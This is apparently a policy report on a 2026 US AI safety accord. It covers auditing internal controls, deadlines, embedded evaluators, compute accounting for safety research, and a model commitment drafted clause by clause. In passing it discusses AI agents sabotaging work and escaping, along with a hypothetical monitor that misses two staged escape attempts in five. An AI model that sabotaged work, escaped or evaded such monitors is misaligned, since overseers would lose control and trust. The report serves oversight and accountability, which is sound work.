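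The charge that the accord relabels existing work is weakest for the outside auditor. Several signatories had paid outsiders to test their models, but the accord calls for a check on whether the company's own controls work. A tester might try to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, while an auditor would check whether the company's filter was running on every version of the model that customers could use, and whether anyone read its alerts. Anthropic had come closest to this in October 2025, when it published a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, which METR and one of Anthropic's own teams had reviewed. OpenAI's four assessors can look at its safeguards as well as its models, but they signed after the accord.

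So the accord probably required little change from Anthropic and OpenAI, and more from xAI and Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that the leader of every major American lab had made this commitment. That may be right for a company that had almost no checks before signing, but a company that changes nothing gets the same credit under the accord. A list of each company's existing checks on the day it signed would have shown the difference.

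### What would the auditor test?

Suppose an AI company has a monitor that should raise an alarm whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet. The company hires an auditor, who reads the policy, picks 100 days at random and finds that the monitor was running on all of them. The auditor reports that the control is operating as intended.

A second auditor stages 50 escape attempts, and the monitor catches 30. The report says that the control misses two attempts in five.

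Both auditors have done what the accord asks, but the company chooses which one to hire. The company also decides what "as intended" means, so if it designed the monitor to catch half of all attempts, the second auditor would have to pass it too.

Desai (2026) makes a similar point in *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune. She heads Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of AI audit, so she has an interest in rules that would favour established auditors. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who may conduct one or what independence requires. For instance, an auditor might have helped design the controls it examines. Or it might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks, in which case customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system.

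Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from a second audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly because careful auditors fear that careless ones will undercut them. This argument is also self-interested, but the fear is reasonable. Auditors in the UN's offset scheme had a similar reason to be lenient.

The National Law Review finds the same gaps. It lists auditors' qualifications, rules on independence, test methods and reporting among the things the accord leaves out. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor, so reports on two companies may not be comparable.

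Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial ties and have their own work independently reviewed. These requirements would help with quality, but they would not show whether an audit was new. Many technology companies already buy a yearly examination of their security controls, called SOC 2. Desai describes a new product that combines this examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A company that added those tests would be doing something new, but it would be relabelling if it only asked its existing auditor to put "model safety" on the cover of the next report.

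### The case for the accord

The National Law Review considers the outside audit the most interesting part of the accord. It argues that managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work, a principle that banks and listed companies have long accepted. A rule about checking controls may also last longer than a rule about how to build a model, because the technology changes so quickly. The board committee matters because a company can have strong financial reasons to release a model before it has resolved a risk, and the committee takes that decision to directors who oversee the managers. The accord does not specify what the directors must do with a bad report.

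The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more enthusiastic. It likes that companies can choose any auditor, since government licensing would bring its usual problems. It also expects audits to help after an accident, because a court could see whether the company had been reckless or had run into a danger nobody knew about. This benefit doesn't depend on companies publishing their audits, since courts can usually demand documents.

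Cato also argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks a public promise, in which case only the decision to sign would be voluntary.

The argument works better for specific promises than for vague ones, whose vagueness makes them both easy to keep and hard to enforce. The FTC would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide. The FTC could much more easily prove that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an outside auditor.

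The FTC's position is also unusual because its chairman was one of two officials Trump chose to lead his AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which now works with the companies to carry out the accord. According to AI Central, he has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, and on 30 September his agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they disclose and contain risks. He has the means and perhaps the wish to hold the companies to their pledges, but he may be slow to announce that an accord he helps to carry out has failed.

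### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The White House then announced deadlines, the first 28 days away. Reuters quotes most of the statement, and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report, adds that the companies must announce a roadmap and timeline for their technical controls.

| Milestone | Deadline | Could existing work meet it? |
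|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company already has a team that checks its controls |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Yes, if an existing contract covers model safety or the company adds it |
| Announce how it will introduce internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Partly: the announcement is new, but it can describe controls already in use |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Yes, if the company writes down its current practice |
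| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 | Partly: the committee can be old, but the review must be new |

The dates clearly improve on the September text. On 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have missed a deadline.

Some of the verbs are also a little stronger. In September the companies said they would "empower" an internal team and "partner with" an auditor, but in December they agreed to "form" the team and "hire" the auditor. The statement doesn't require the team or the contract to date from after the accord, although "form" and "hire" suggest something new, so a company that hired its auditor in 2024 can say it has already complied. The wording is weaker for the board meeting, which the companies "will aim to" hold.

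The meeting is still the hardest milestone to satisfy with old work, because no committee could have reviewed compliance with the accord before the accord existed. But the review may take up ten minutes of a meeting already on the directors' calendars.

The auditor's job also seems to have changed. Under the September text, the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, whereas the December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety". If that means testing models, most leading companies have paid for it for years and could easily use an existing contract to meet the one layer that looked new for most of them. The White House may, however, have been summarising loosely.

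The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they must have any standards for the auditor to apply. TNOnline reports that the signatories stressed the importance of developing standards for audits of internal controls, so those do not exist yet either. The first auditors may have to help write the standards they later use, and Desai warns about firms that examine controls they helped to design.

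Suppose the invented company from the start of the report had signed the accord. It already has a testing department, a yearly contract with a computer security auditor, and a board committee that reviews its accounts. In December it names the testing department its internal team, adds a paragraph on model safety to the auditor's contract, and publishes a plan describing its current tests. In January it writes up those tests as its minimum standards, and the board committee spends the last ten minutes of its meeting on the accord. The company has met all five deadlines without its engineers changing anything they do.

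The signatories' promise to meet regularly works in a similar way. TNOnline reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which companies already used to fulfil one of the 2023 White House promises. The forum may do useful new work under the accord, but membership alone doesn't show that it has.

### Evaluators inside the company

The companies also made their own promises that autumn, some more definite than the accord. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law to require such evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

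That phrase is useful because it separates the new promise from what companies did before. Scripps News notes that Anthropic was already working with third-party evaluators, and so were others. An evaluator who gets a model for two weeks before its release sees only what the company sends, while one with an employee's access can open the logs and ask an engineer why a test disappeared from the results.

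OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors come close to this, and they pass a start-date test because they postdate the promise. METR had investigated OpenAI's incidents before, so that relationship is not new, but the breadth of access seems to be. For any company, the most important questions are whether the evaluators can publish a finding the company dislikes and whether the company can then end their contract.

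OpenAI also said that it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. The top of that range is twice the bottom, and readers can't judge the size of the change without knowing safety's previous share. A company could go from 2 to 10 percent by cutting other training, which would be a large change, or it could report the same rise without reallocating any compute by starting to count the monitoring of its own models as safety work.

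### A delay, a wait and 100 people

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successors, and move more staff to safety. He said no incident had prompted these steps.

Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that Amodei considers this substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. But outsiders never saw the original schedule. Large projects often start late for reasons such as missing chips or unfinished software, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, but the announcement alone cannot rule it out.

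A company that starts training late can still finish on the original date by using more chips. If training would have taken 20 weeks, the company can start six weeks late, use 43 percent more chips and finish in 14 weeks. The delay would still give Anthropic the time it wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment before training began, but it would disappoint anyone who had hoped it would slow the race between companies.

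Anthropic could have made the delay checkable by giving its schedule to an outside evaluator before the decision. The evaluator could then have compared the planned date with the date the chips went into use.

Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These moves are easier to check than the delay, since staff records show who worked where in October and in February. Anthropic also named the teams that most of the first group came from, so an auditor would know which teams should have shrunk.

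Some cases would remain doubtful. Anthropic is also improving its training exercises and data to make its models better aligned, so an engineer who built such exercises in October might be doing much the same work in December under the heading of alignment. The length of the moves also matters. A hundred people moved for six weeks would provide less than 12 person-years of work, while the same people moved for a full year would provide almost nine times as much. Scripps News says Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to make the moves, but a team list from late 2027 would show whether they lasted.

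Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That count is weak evidence of safety without some account of how serious the issues were, and a company that searches harder will usually find more.

The 14-day wait is the easiest of these pledges to verify because an evaluator needs only the date a model finished training and the date someone first used it for research on future models. Computer systems record both dates, so an evaluator with an employee's access could compare them without judging anyone's motives or learning how the model works.

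Even this needs a definition of when training ends. Companies usually train a model in stages. Suppose the main stage ends on 1 March and a later one, which rewards the model for good answers, ends on 20 March. If the waiting period starts after the main stage, researchers can use the model from 15 March, before its training is complete. If it starts after the later stage, they must wait until 3 April. Anthropic would also have to say whether testing a model on research tasks counts as using it for research, because a broad definition of "testing" could cover a lot of real work.

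A promise can be easy to check without changing anything. If Anthropic's researchers usually waited three weeks for a new model anyway, the 14-day rule would not change what they do. Anthropic could use the same logs to publish the gap between the two dates for its last few models, and anyone could then see whether 14 days was longer than its normal practice.

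## Compute accounts: defining what counts as safety work

The logs that would let an evaluator check Anthropic's 14-day wait also record every job that runs on the company's chips, so a share of compute looks like a good unit for a promise about safety research. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to safety research in 2023, and said in 2026 that it had moved 5 to 10 percent to safety.

*AI and compute*, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of how fast training runs were growing, made the case for counting compute. It named better algorithms, data and compute as the sources of progress in AI, and called compute "unusually quantifiable" because the other two are difficult to track. A company with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so giving more of them to safety research leaves fewer for other work.

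The weak point in a compute account is the label on each job. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites research showing that companies renting out chips can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but notes that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, which makes models more capable.

Suppose an engineer trains a small model to judge whether a larger model's answers are true. The company could use the judge to catch a model that lies to its users, or to reward the larger model for right answers, which would make it better at almost everything. The chips, the hours and most of the code are the same in both cases, and the engineer decides whether to enter "safety" or "capability" on the form. Entering "safety" is enough to raise m, the renamed work in the earlier arithmetic.

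### When safety scores rise with ability

Measuring whether a company's models are getting safer would let an outsider ignore the labels, but it is difficult because results on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. Richard Ren and colleagues showed this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of dozens of language models on common tests of ability into a single score for each model, then compared that score with the model's results on safety tests.

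One safety test consists of questions about common misconceptions, and a model that knows more repeats fewer of them. A company could therefore train a larger model in the ordinary way and present its improved safety scores as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Scores on other safety tests, such as some for bias, did not closely track general ability. Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research as work on goals that measurements show to be separable from general ability.

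A test whose scores rise with a model's ability can still be useful, since a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for its users whatever the reason. But a higher score can't show that a company did extra safety work, because the score would have risen without it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that existing data, mostly from capability tests, may not reveal whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and it proposes new measures to track this. Without an agreed measure of results, a safety commitment has to rely on measuring inputs instead, and compute is the easiest one to count.

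### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, contains some of the most detailed figures. It covers how much of Anthropic's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

For the last of these, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12 percent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of the work Anthropic counted as safety.

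Anthropic called these figures conservative. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A company trying to maximise its safety figure would have counted that compute as safety work. The rule still leaves room for judgement, because a job that mostly helps safety but also makes models somewhat more capable would apparently count entirely as safety work.

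Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs. Fifty people reading a model's answers use almost no compute, so a team using 6 percent of the compute could include a much larger share of the staff. The company expected its numbers to change if AI developers agreed to slow down together.

Reports disagree about what the 12 percent is a share of. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. Soni and Infobae both describe it as the share of AI-driven research that went to safety, which is more likely. If Soni and Infobae are right, and agents used, for example, 30 of every 100 units of research compute, then 3.6 of those units went to safety. If EconoTimes is right, agents used 12 of every 100 units, and nobody outside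 the company knows how many of those went to safety.

Anthropic published the 6 percent figure as a snapshot rather than a commitment, and would have to make several changes to turn it into a baseline.

- **Measure a longer period.** Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute for research in an ordinary week, 60 of them for safety. In a week when it also runs a large training job of 1,000 units, the same safety work falls from 6 to 3 percent. If the company happened to take its baseline in that second week, it could later "double" its safety share by finishing the training job. An average over a quarter or a year would smooth out most of this.
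- **Record hours as well as shares.** A company whose compute triples can keep its share at 6 percent and do three times as much safety work, or keep the work the same and let the share fall to 2 percent. Readers need both numbers to know which has happened. If the total is secret, an outside evaluator could hold it.
- **Keep the logs and the rule.** If Anthropic later decides to count half of all mixed work as safety, it should apply that rule to the July jobs too. It can do so only if it still has the records of those jobs, including enough detail to sort them again.
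- **Let someone else sort a sample.** The estimate is a self-report, but Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as these. An evaluator who sorted a few hundred of the July jobs without seeing the company's labels would show how often two honest people disagree.

### Accounts that an auditor could check

Two months after Anthropic's disclosure, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how every leading company could keep accounts of this kind. Dean and Larsen mainly aim to slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research. Companies could use that compute to serve customers or study safety.

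The accounts start with a database of everything that runs on the company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the owner. Entries for research jobs also record the code and data used, any jobs or agents the job started, and the agent that started it. AI agents now launch many jobs themselves, and with these links an auditor could trace a harmless-looking job to whatever came out of it. The entry for a monitoring job lists the jobs it monitors. If a customer's contract bars the company from keeping their data, the database leaves out what they typed.

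The company then converts its chips to a single unit, such as the work one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does in an hour. Suppose it has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and each new chip does three times as much work. If safety researchers get 40 of the old chips, they have 20 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because the new chips do the work of 300 old ones. This conversion would have mattered for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly got mostly old chips.

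Next, AI systems and people sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments to improve algorithms, making and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of models inside the company to support these activities. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance during repairs or before new chips were put into use.

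The result might look like this invented disclosure:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguards that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen elsewhere put capabilities at 66 percent in this example, the sum of the first and third rows. During a slowdown, they imagine 20 percent for capabilities and 51 percent for customers.

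The table also supports more than one true answer to how much compute goes to safety. The fifth row is 4 percent of all compute but 6 percent of research compute (4 out of 68), which happens to match Anthropic's July figure. A company that also counted its safeguards could say 8 percent. It could report any of the three without changing or renaming any jobs, so a promise has to specify which rows count as safety and which total they are a share of.

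The company publishes these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish all this where the law punishes false statements.

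The random sample is a cheap way to discourage relabelling. Suppose that 10 percent of the compute in the non-capabilities category really belongs to capabilities. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one such project is about

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96 percent

If only 2 percent of compute is mislabelled, the chance of catching it falls to 45 percent, but there would be another draw two weeks later. Sampling in proportion to compute also makes the largest projects, where a wrong label does the most damage, the most likely to be drawn.

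The sample is less useful for measuring how much is misclassified. If readers think that 3 of the 30 projects are misclassified, the best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. Readers also depend on the company's own descriptions, and one like "Improving the reliability of model reasoning" could describe a safety project or a plan to sell a better product.

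The last step is a third-party audit. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade it. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed scheme, so it deserves less weight than a result from a real audit.

Whether an error of 6 percent is small depends on the promise. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm that a company had cut the share used for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. But research with little effect on capabilities takes up only 4 percent in the example, and the auditor could not confirm that a company had doubled that to 8 percent.

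The two main ways a company can misreport are leaving compute out of the accounts and putting capabilities work in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen mention that executives might lie or staff might hide things from them, but honest staff can make the same errors. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report explicitly state that the company is not omitting compute or miscategorising capabilities work. A chief executive who has to make that statement has a good reason to investigate first.

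### When in doubt, call it capability

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to classify doubtful jobs. They define capabilities work, the category that a law or pledge would limit, and let companies exclude only certain activities from it. Promises about safety usually define safety work instead and leave everything else undefined.

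They want a definition under which cutting the compute spent on capabilities would slow AI progress a lot, even if companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to avoid the label. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on where a job belongs, even if those experts disagree about how useful it is.

The simplest workable definition counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield accept a more complicated one because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Its exceptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If either proved too hard to judge, they would drop that exception and count the work as capabilities.

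Two principles settle most of the remaining cases. It is better to count harmless work as capabilities work than to miss work that speeds up AI. Auditors can also ignore jobs that use very little compute, so an auditor with 10,000 small jobs and 50 large ones can focus on the large ones.

Suppose the invented company uses 10,000 chip-hours on four research jobs in a week. The columns classify the jobs under three rules. The first rule counts a job as safety work if it helps safety at all, the second if it helps safety more than capability, and the third only if it is narrowly about safety.

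| Job | Chip-hours | Helps safety | Mostly safety | Narrowly safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a finished model would help someone make a weapon | 200 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training a model to spot sabotage and mistakes in code that AI agents write | 300 | Counts | Counts | No |
| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | 600 | Counts | No | No |
| Training a larger model | 8,900 | No | No | No |
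| Safety's share | | 11% | 5% | 2% |

The company learns about a danger from the weapons test, which does not train the model. The code checker is mainly meant to catch agents that misbehave, but it also helps engineers write better software, so it fails the strictest rule. The third job makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests and better at everything customers want, in roughly equal measure. Anthropic's treatment of its July jobs resembles the middle rule, and both November proposals are closer to the last rule.

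If the company had promised 11 percent, it would already have kept its promise under the loosest rule, but under the strictest it would need another 900 chip-hours of work like the weapons test. A determined manager could also use the loosest rule to argue that the larger model helps safety, since researchers need advanced models to study advanced risks. That would raise safety's share to 100 percent.

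The rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the first, a critic has to show that a job does nothing for safety without seeing the company's files, whereas under the last, the company, which has the files, has to show that the job does little for capability. The hydrogen tax credit uses a similar default, because a producer who can't show certificates for clean electricity has to use the grid's average emissions.

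However, a company could respect a limit on capabilities work by selling more, without doing any more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, most of the compute taken from capabilities work goes to customers. Anyone who wants more safety research also has to ask for a minimum amount, and use the strict rule to decide what counts towards it.

### Which work should give up the chips?

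Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to examine whether a larger share of compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model has one AI company and a regulator. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts, and the model assumes a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan took the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says that its probabilities are judgements and not estimates. The regulator tries to minimise the risk of losing control while limiting how much service customers lose and delaying no new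 capability by more than 12 months.

Gan's equations show the effect of giving safety a larger share of compute. A post on the web forum LessWrong has proposed 25 percent once AI reaches a set level of capability. Suppose the company in the model raises its share from 5 to 25 percent at the start.

- If customers pay, their share falls from 45 to 25 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and every new capability arrives on its original date.
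- If capability research pays, its share falls from 50 to 30 percent. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of compute, so it falls to √0.6, or 77 percent of what it was. Since total compute keeps doubling, the company finishes after about 21 months instead of 18.

A two-fifths cut in research compute therefore delays AI progress by only about three months, which may disappoint people who hope that a safety share will slow AI down much. Slower research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also means that each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

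The better source of compute for safety work depends on whether customers can use the chips once capability research is finished. If they can use them straight away, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month that the research is delayed. It is then better to take the safety compute from customers' share during the 18 months. If the chips were built for training and can't serve customers, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up compute too. In Gan's baseline, the answer changes when customers' later share is 63.5 percent.

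The result also depends on how compute is initially split between research and customers. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading company, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. When research has that much compute, cutting its share by a few percentage points causes little delay, and in the model it is better to take compute from research even if customers could use every chip afterwards.

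The model also implies that, when customers pay, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should be higher early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month. OpenAI's 2023 promise allowed the company to do the opposite and leave most of the compute to the last of its four years.

Gan finds that early spending on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent when customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the chance at full speed is only 25 percent, early spending cuts it to 14 percent.

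Those gains assume that the extra compute goes to safety research. If the company had only relabelled 20 points of capability research as safety research, it would report the same shares, but the danger would not change. Gan allows for genuine safety work that also makes models more capable. He finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share early, before knowing how well safety research works, unless safety work has this side effect. If it does, the same share is more or less burdensome than the regulator expected. So the boundary between safety and capability research affects the result even in a model where everyone reports truthfully.

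Other targets use different totals. Gan mentions a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is a share of money for a broad category, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of chip-hours for a narrow one, so comparing them doesn't show that the company should do more than five times as much. A company that paid 100 safety researchers and gave them few chips would look far better by share of budget than by share of chip-hours.

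### Disputed borders

All these schemes require someone to separate capabilities work from other work, a distinction their own designers find blurry. Westover and Sheffield say that no classification could perfectly identify the activities that will end up improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use the non-capabilities compute to advance capabilities much.

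That may be enough for a limit on capabilities, where misclassifying 4 percent hardly affects the total. It is less reassuring for a promise about safety research, where more of the work can be disputed than undisputed. Interpretability is a likely example. Anthropic counts it as safety, but a researcher who learns how a model reasons may also learn how to make it reason better. Two companies that classify it differently could report very different safety shares for the same work, much as Sweden, Denmark and Japan gave different climate labels to their funding for the same organisation.

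The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids having to define safety work. It is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, and one way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute to run models. An auditor would then only have to tell running a model from training one, which is much easier than telling safety work from other work. But safety research on the companies' chips would stop too.

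### Secrets

An auditor who classifies compute jobs has to see what they are for, and the code and data behind them are among a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

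Anthropic had a serious reason to remove material from the report, since publishing details that helped rivals build better models faster would do harm. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the report.

Compute accounts could reveal less. Publishing shares of a total reveals little about how a company trains its models, and the auditor can keep the total secret. Dean and Larsen's sample draws only on non-capabilities projects, so rivals would mostly learn about safety work. But the auditor has to examine the capabilities category and whatever the company might have left out of the accounts, which is where the secrets are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the outside evaluators now working inside AI companies are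 not getting the full "employee-like access" they were promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

He also suspects that a required risk report would be easy to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety document to comply with a California law in addition to its existing policy. A company could likewise classify its compute one way for the regulator and another way for its managers. An auditor should therefore ask to see the categories the company uses to set its own budgets.

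### Useful work that the rule discourages

The strict default has a drawback that Westover and Sheffield deliberately accept. In the table of four jobs, staff at the invented company might honestly describe 1,100 chip-hours as safety work, but only 200 count under the strict rule. The other 900 include chip-hours for a tool that catches sabotage by AI agents, which the public would presumably like the company to have.

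A limit on capabilities compute puts more pressure on the code checker than a minimum for safety compute does. Under a minimum, work on the code checker is allowed but doesn't count toward the promise, so the risk is that the company will move compute from it to work that does count, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Under a limit of 2,000 chip-hours for capabilities, every hour used on the code checker is one the company can't use to improve its product, so the code checker would probably be among the first things cut.

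One remedy is to report mixed work on its own line, so that companies get some recognition for it but can't count it toward the minimum. This would help with a safety promise but not with a limit on capabilities work, because mixed work must still either count toward that limit or not.

### What a chip-hour buys

Even if every hour of compute were classified correctly, the account would still count hours, and an hour on the same chip does more each year as methods improve. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that not all uses of compute contribute equally to what a model can do, and recommends periodically checking whether compute still captures what drives capabilities. A METR staff member, speaking for himself and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that a large part of the recent speed-up in AI research seems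 to come from using compute more efficiently, not from using more of it.

Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example, while its total compute stays the same. If its methods become 3.3 times as efficient, it can do as much capabilities research as before, and an auditor would still correctly report that it had kept to the limit. OpenAI's alternative of measuring how well a model predicts text would capture some of that gain, but thezvi notes that it covers only the first stage of training. It also doesn't measure safety research.

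Efficiency gains matter less when a commitment sets a minimum share of compute for safety, because better methods can also make each hour of safety research more productive. The share keeps roughly the same meaning from year to year if safety researchers get the same quality of chips and access to new methods as everyone else.

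## Drafting a safety commitment clause by clause

Suppose an AI company announces, "We will devote substantially more resources to safety." In 2026 it used 100 million H100 chip-hours for research, including 6 million for safety. It expects to use 200 million for research in 2027.

The lab can keep this promise without doing any new safety work. If it relabels 10 units of reliability testing as safety research, it can report 16 units, 167 percent more than in 2026. Its real safety research is still 6 units, and its share of research compute has fallen from 6 percent to 3 percent.

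In January 2027, after the 2026 accounts have closed, a government asks the company for wording an outsider could check. The seven passages below make up the new text.

### The new text

> 1. In 2027 the company will at least double both the share and the amount of its research compute that goes to safety research, measured in H100-hours. Research compute means all of the company's compute except what is used to serve customers, used to screen for misuse, or left idle.

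"Resources" could mean staff, money or chips, so the company could have picked whichever grew fastest. A fixed unit prevents it from counting an hour on an old chip as a full hour, and a fixed total prevents it from leaving out its largest training runs. The minimum number of hours matters if research shrinks, because a share can rise while the hours fall.

> 2. In 2026 the company used 100 million H100-hours for research, of which 6 million went to safety research. Annex A lists every safety project from that year, with its hours and any budget already approved for 2027. If the company changes a definition or a way of counting, it also applies the change to the 2026 figures.

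With these figures, "double" means 12 percent, or 24 of the 200 units. The list stops the company from leaving a project out of the 2026 figure and presenting it as new a year later.

The last sentence means that relabelling existing work makes the target harder to meet. Suppose the company did 10 units of reliability testing in 2026 as well. If it now calls that work safety research, the 2026 share becomes 16 percent and the target becomes 32 percent, or 64 units. The target rises by 40 units, while the safety research the company can report rises by only 10.

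> 3. Hours above the 2026 level count only if they go to a project the company approved after 1 January 2027, or take an older project beyond its approved budget. Testing, security and monitoring, listed in annex B, will keep at least their 2026 hours.

This passage combines a start-date test with a net-increase test. Without it, the company could count growth it had already planned, or take the chips from neighbouring work. If annex A shows that managers had already approved 4 extra units for safety in 2027, those 4 don't count.

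> 4. Safety research is work that looks for or prevents serious harm from AI models and does little to make them more capable. Annex C gives 50 sorted examples from 2026. The company reports mixed jobs on a separate line. Doubtful jobs do not count as safety research.

Westover and Sheffield proposed this strict default for doubtful work. The examples help because two people who disagree about a definition can often agree that a new job is more like example 17 than example 31.

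> 5. The share will be at least 12 percent in each calendar year from 2027 to 2029, and at least 9 percent in every quarter from April 2027.

OpenAI's 2023 promise let it leave most of the compute until the last of four years. Under this schedule, an outsider can tell by the summer whether the company is on track. The requirements for later years prevent the company from doing a burst of safety work in 2027 and then returning to 3 percent.

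> 6. The company will keep its record of every research job until 2032. The government will choose an auditor that had no part in designing the accounts. The auditor will check the 2026 figures within 90 days of signing and a random sample of jobs every quarter, and will publish its conclusions. The company may remove trade secrets from the report but not the conclusions.

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as developers could in the UN's carbon offset scheme. The auditor's right to publish also matters, because if the auditor can report only to the board, the public has to rely on the company's own account.

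> 7. If the company misses a minimum, it will announce the shortfall within 30 days and make up the missing hours over the next two quarters. Until then it will not start a training run larger than any it has done before. The chief executive will sign every report. The company will give six months' notice of any change to this text.

Without the limit on training runs, a company could miss the target, apologise and carry on, or rewrite the promise in the week it failed. The limit also gives the engineers who want the next large model a reason to care whether the safety researchers get their chips.

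### What each version reports

The table follows the company through four possible versions of 2027. It uses 200 units for research in all of them.

| What the company does | Report under the original sentence | Report under the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps safety at 6 units and renames 10 units of testing | 16 units, up 167% | 6 units, or 3%; 18 units short |
| Lets safety grow in line with research | 12 units, doubled | 12 units, or 6%; 12 units short |
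| Adds 18 units, 10 of them taken from annex B work | 24 units, quadrupled | 24 units, or 12%, but annex B is 10 units below its minimum |
| Adds 18 units and leaves annex B alone | 24 units, quadrupled | 24 units, or 12%; promise kept |

Under the original sentence all four are successes, and a reader of the press release would rank the third equal to the fourth.

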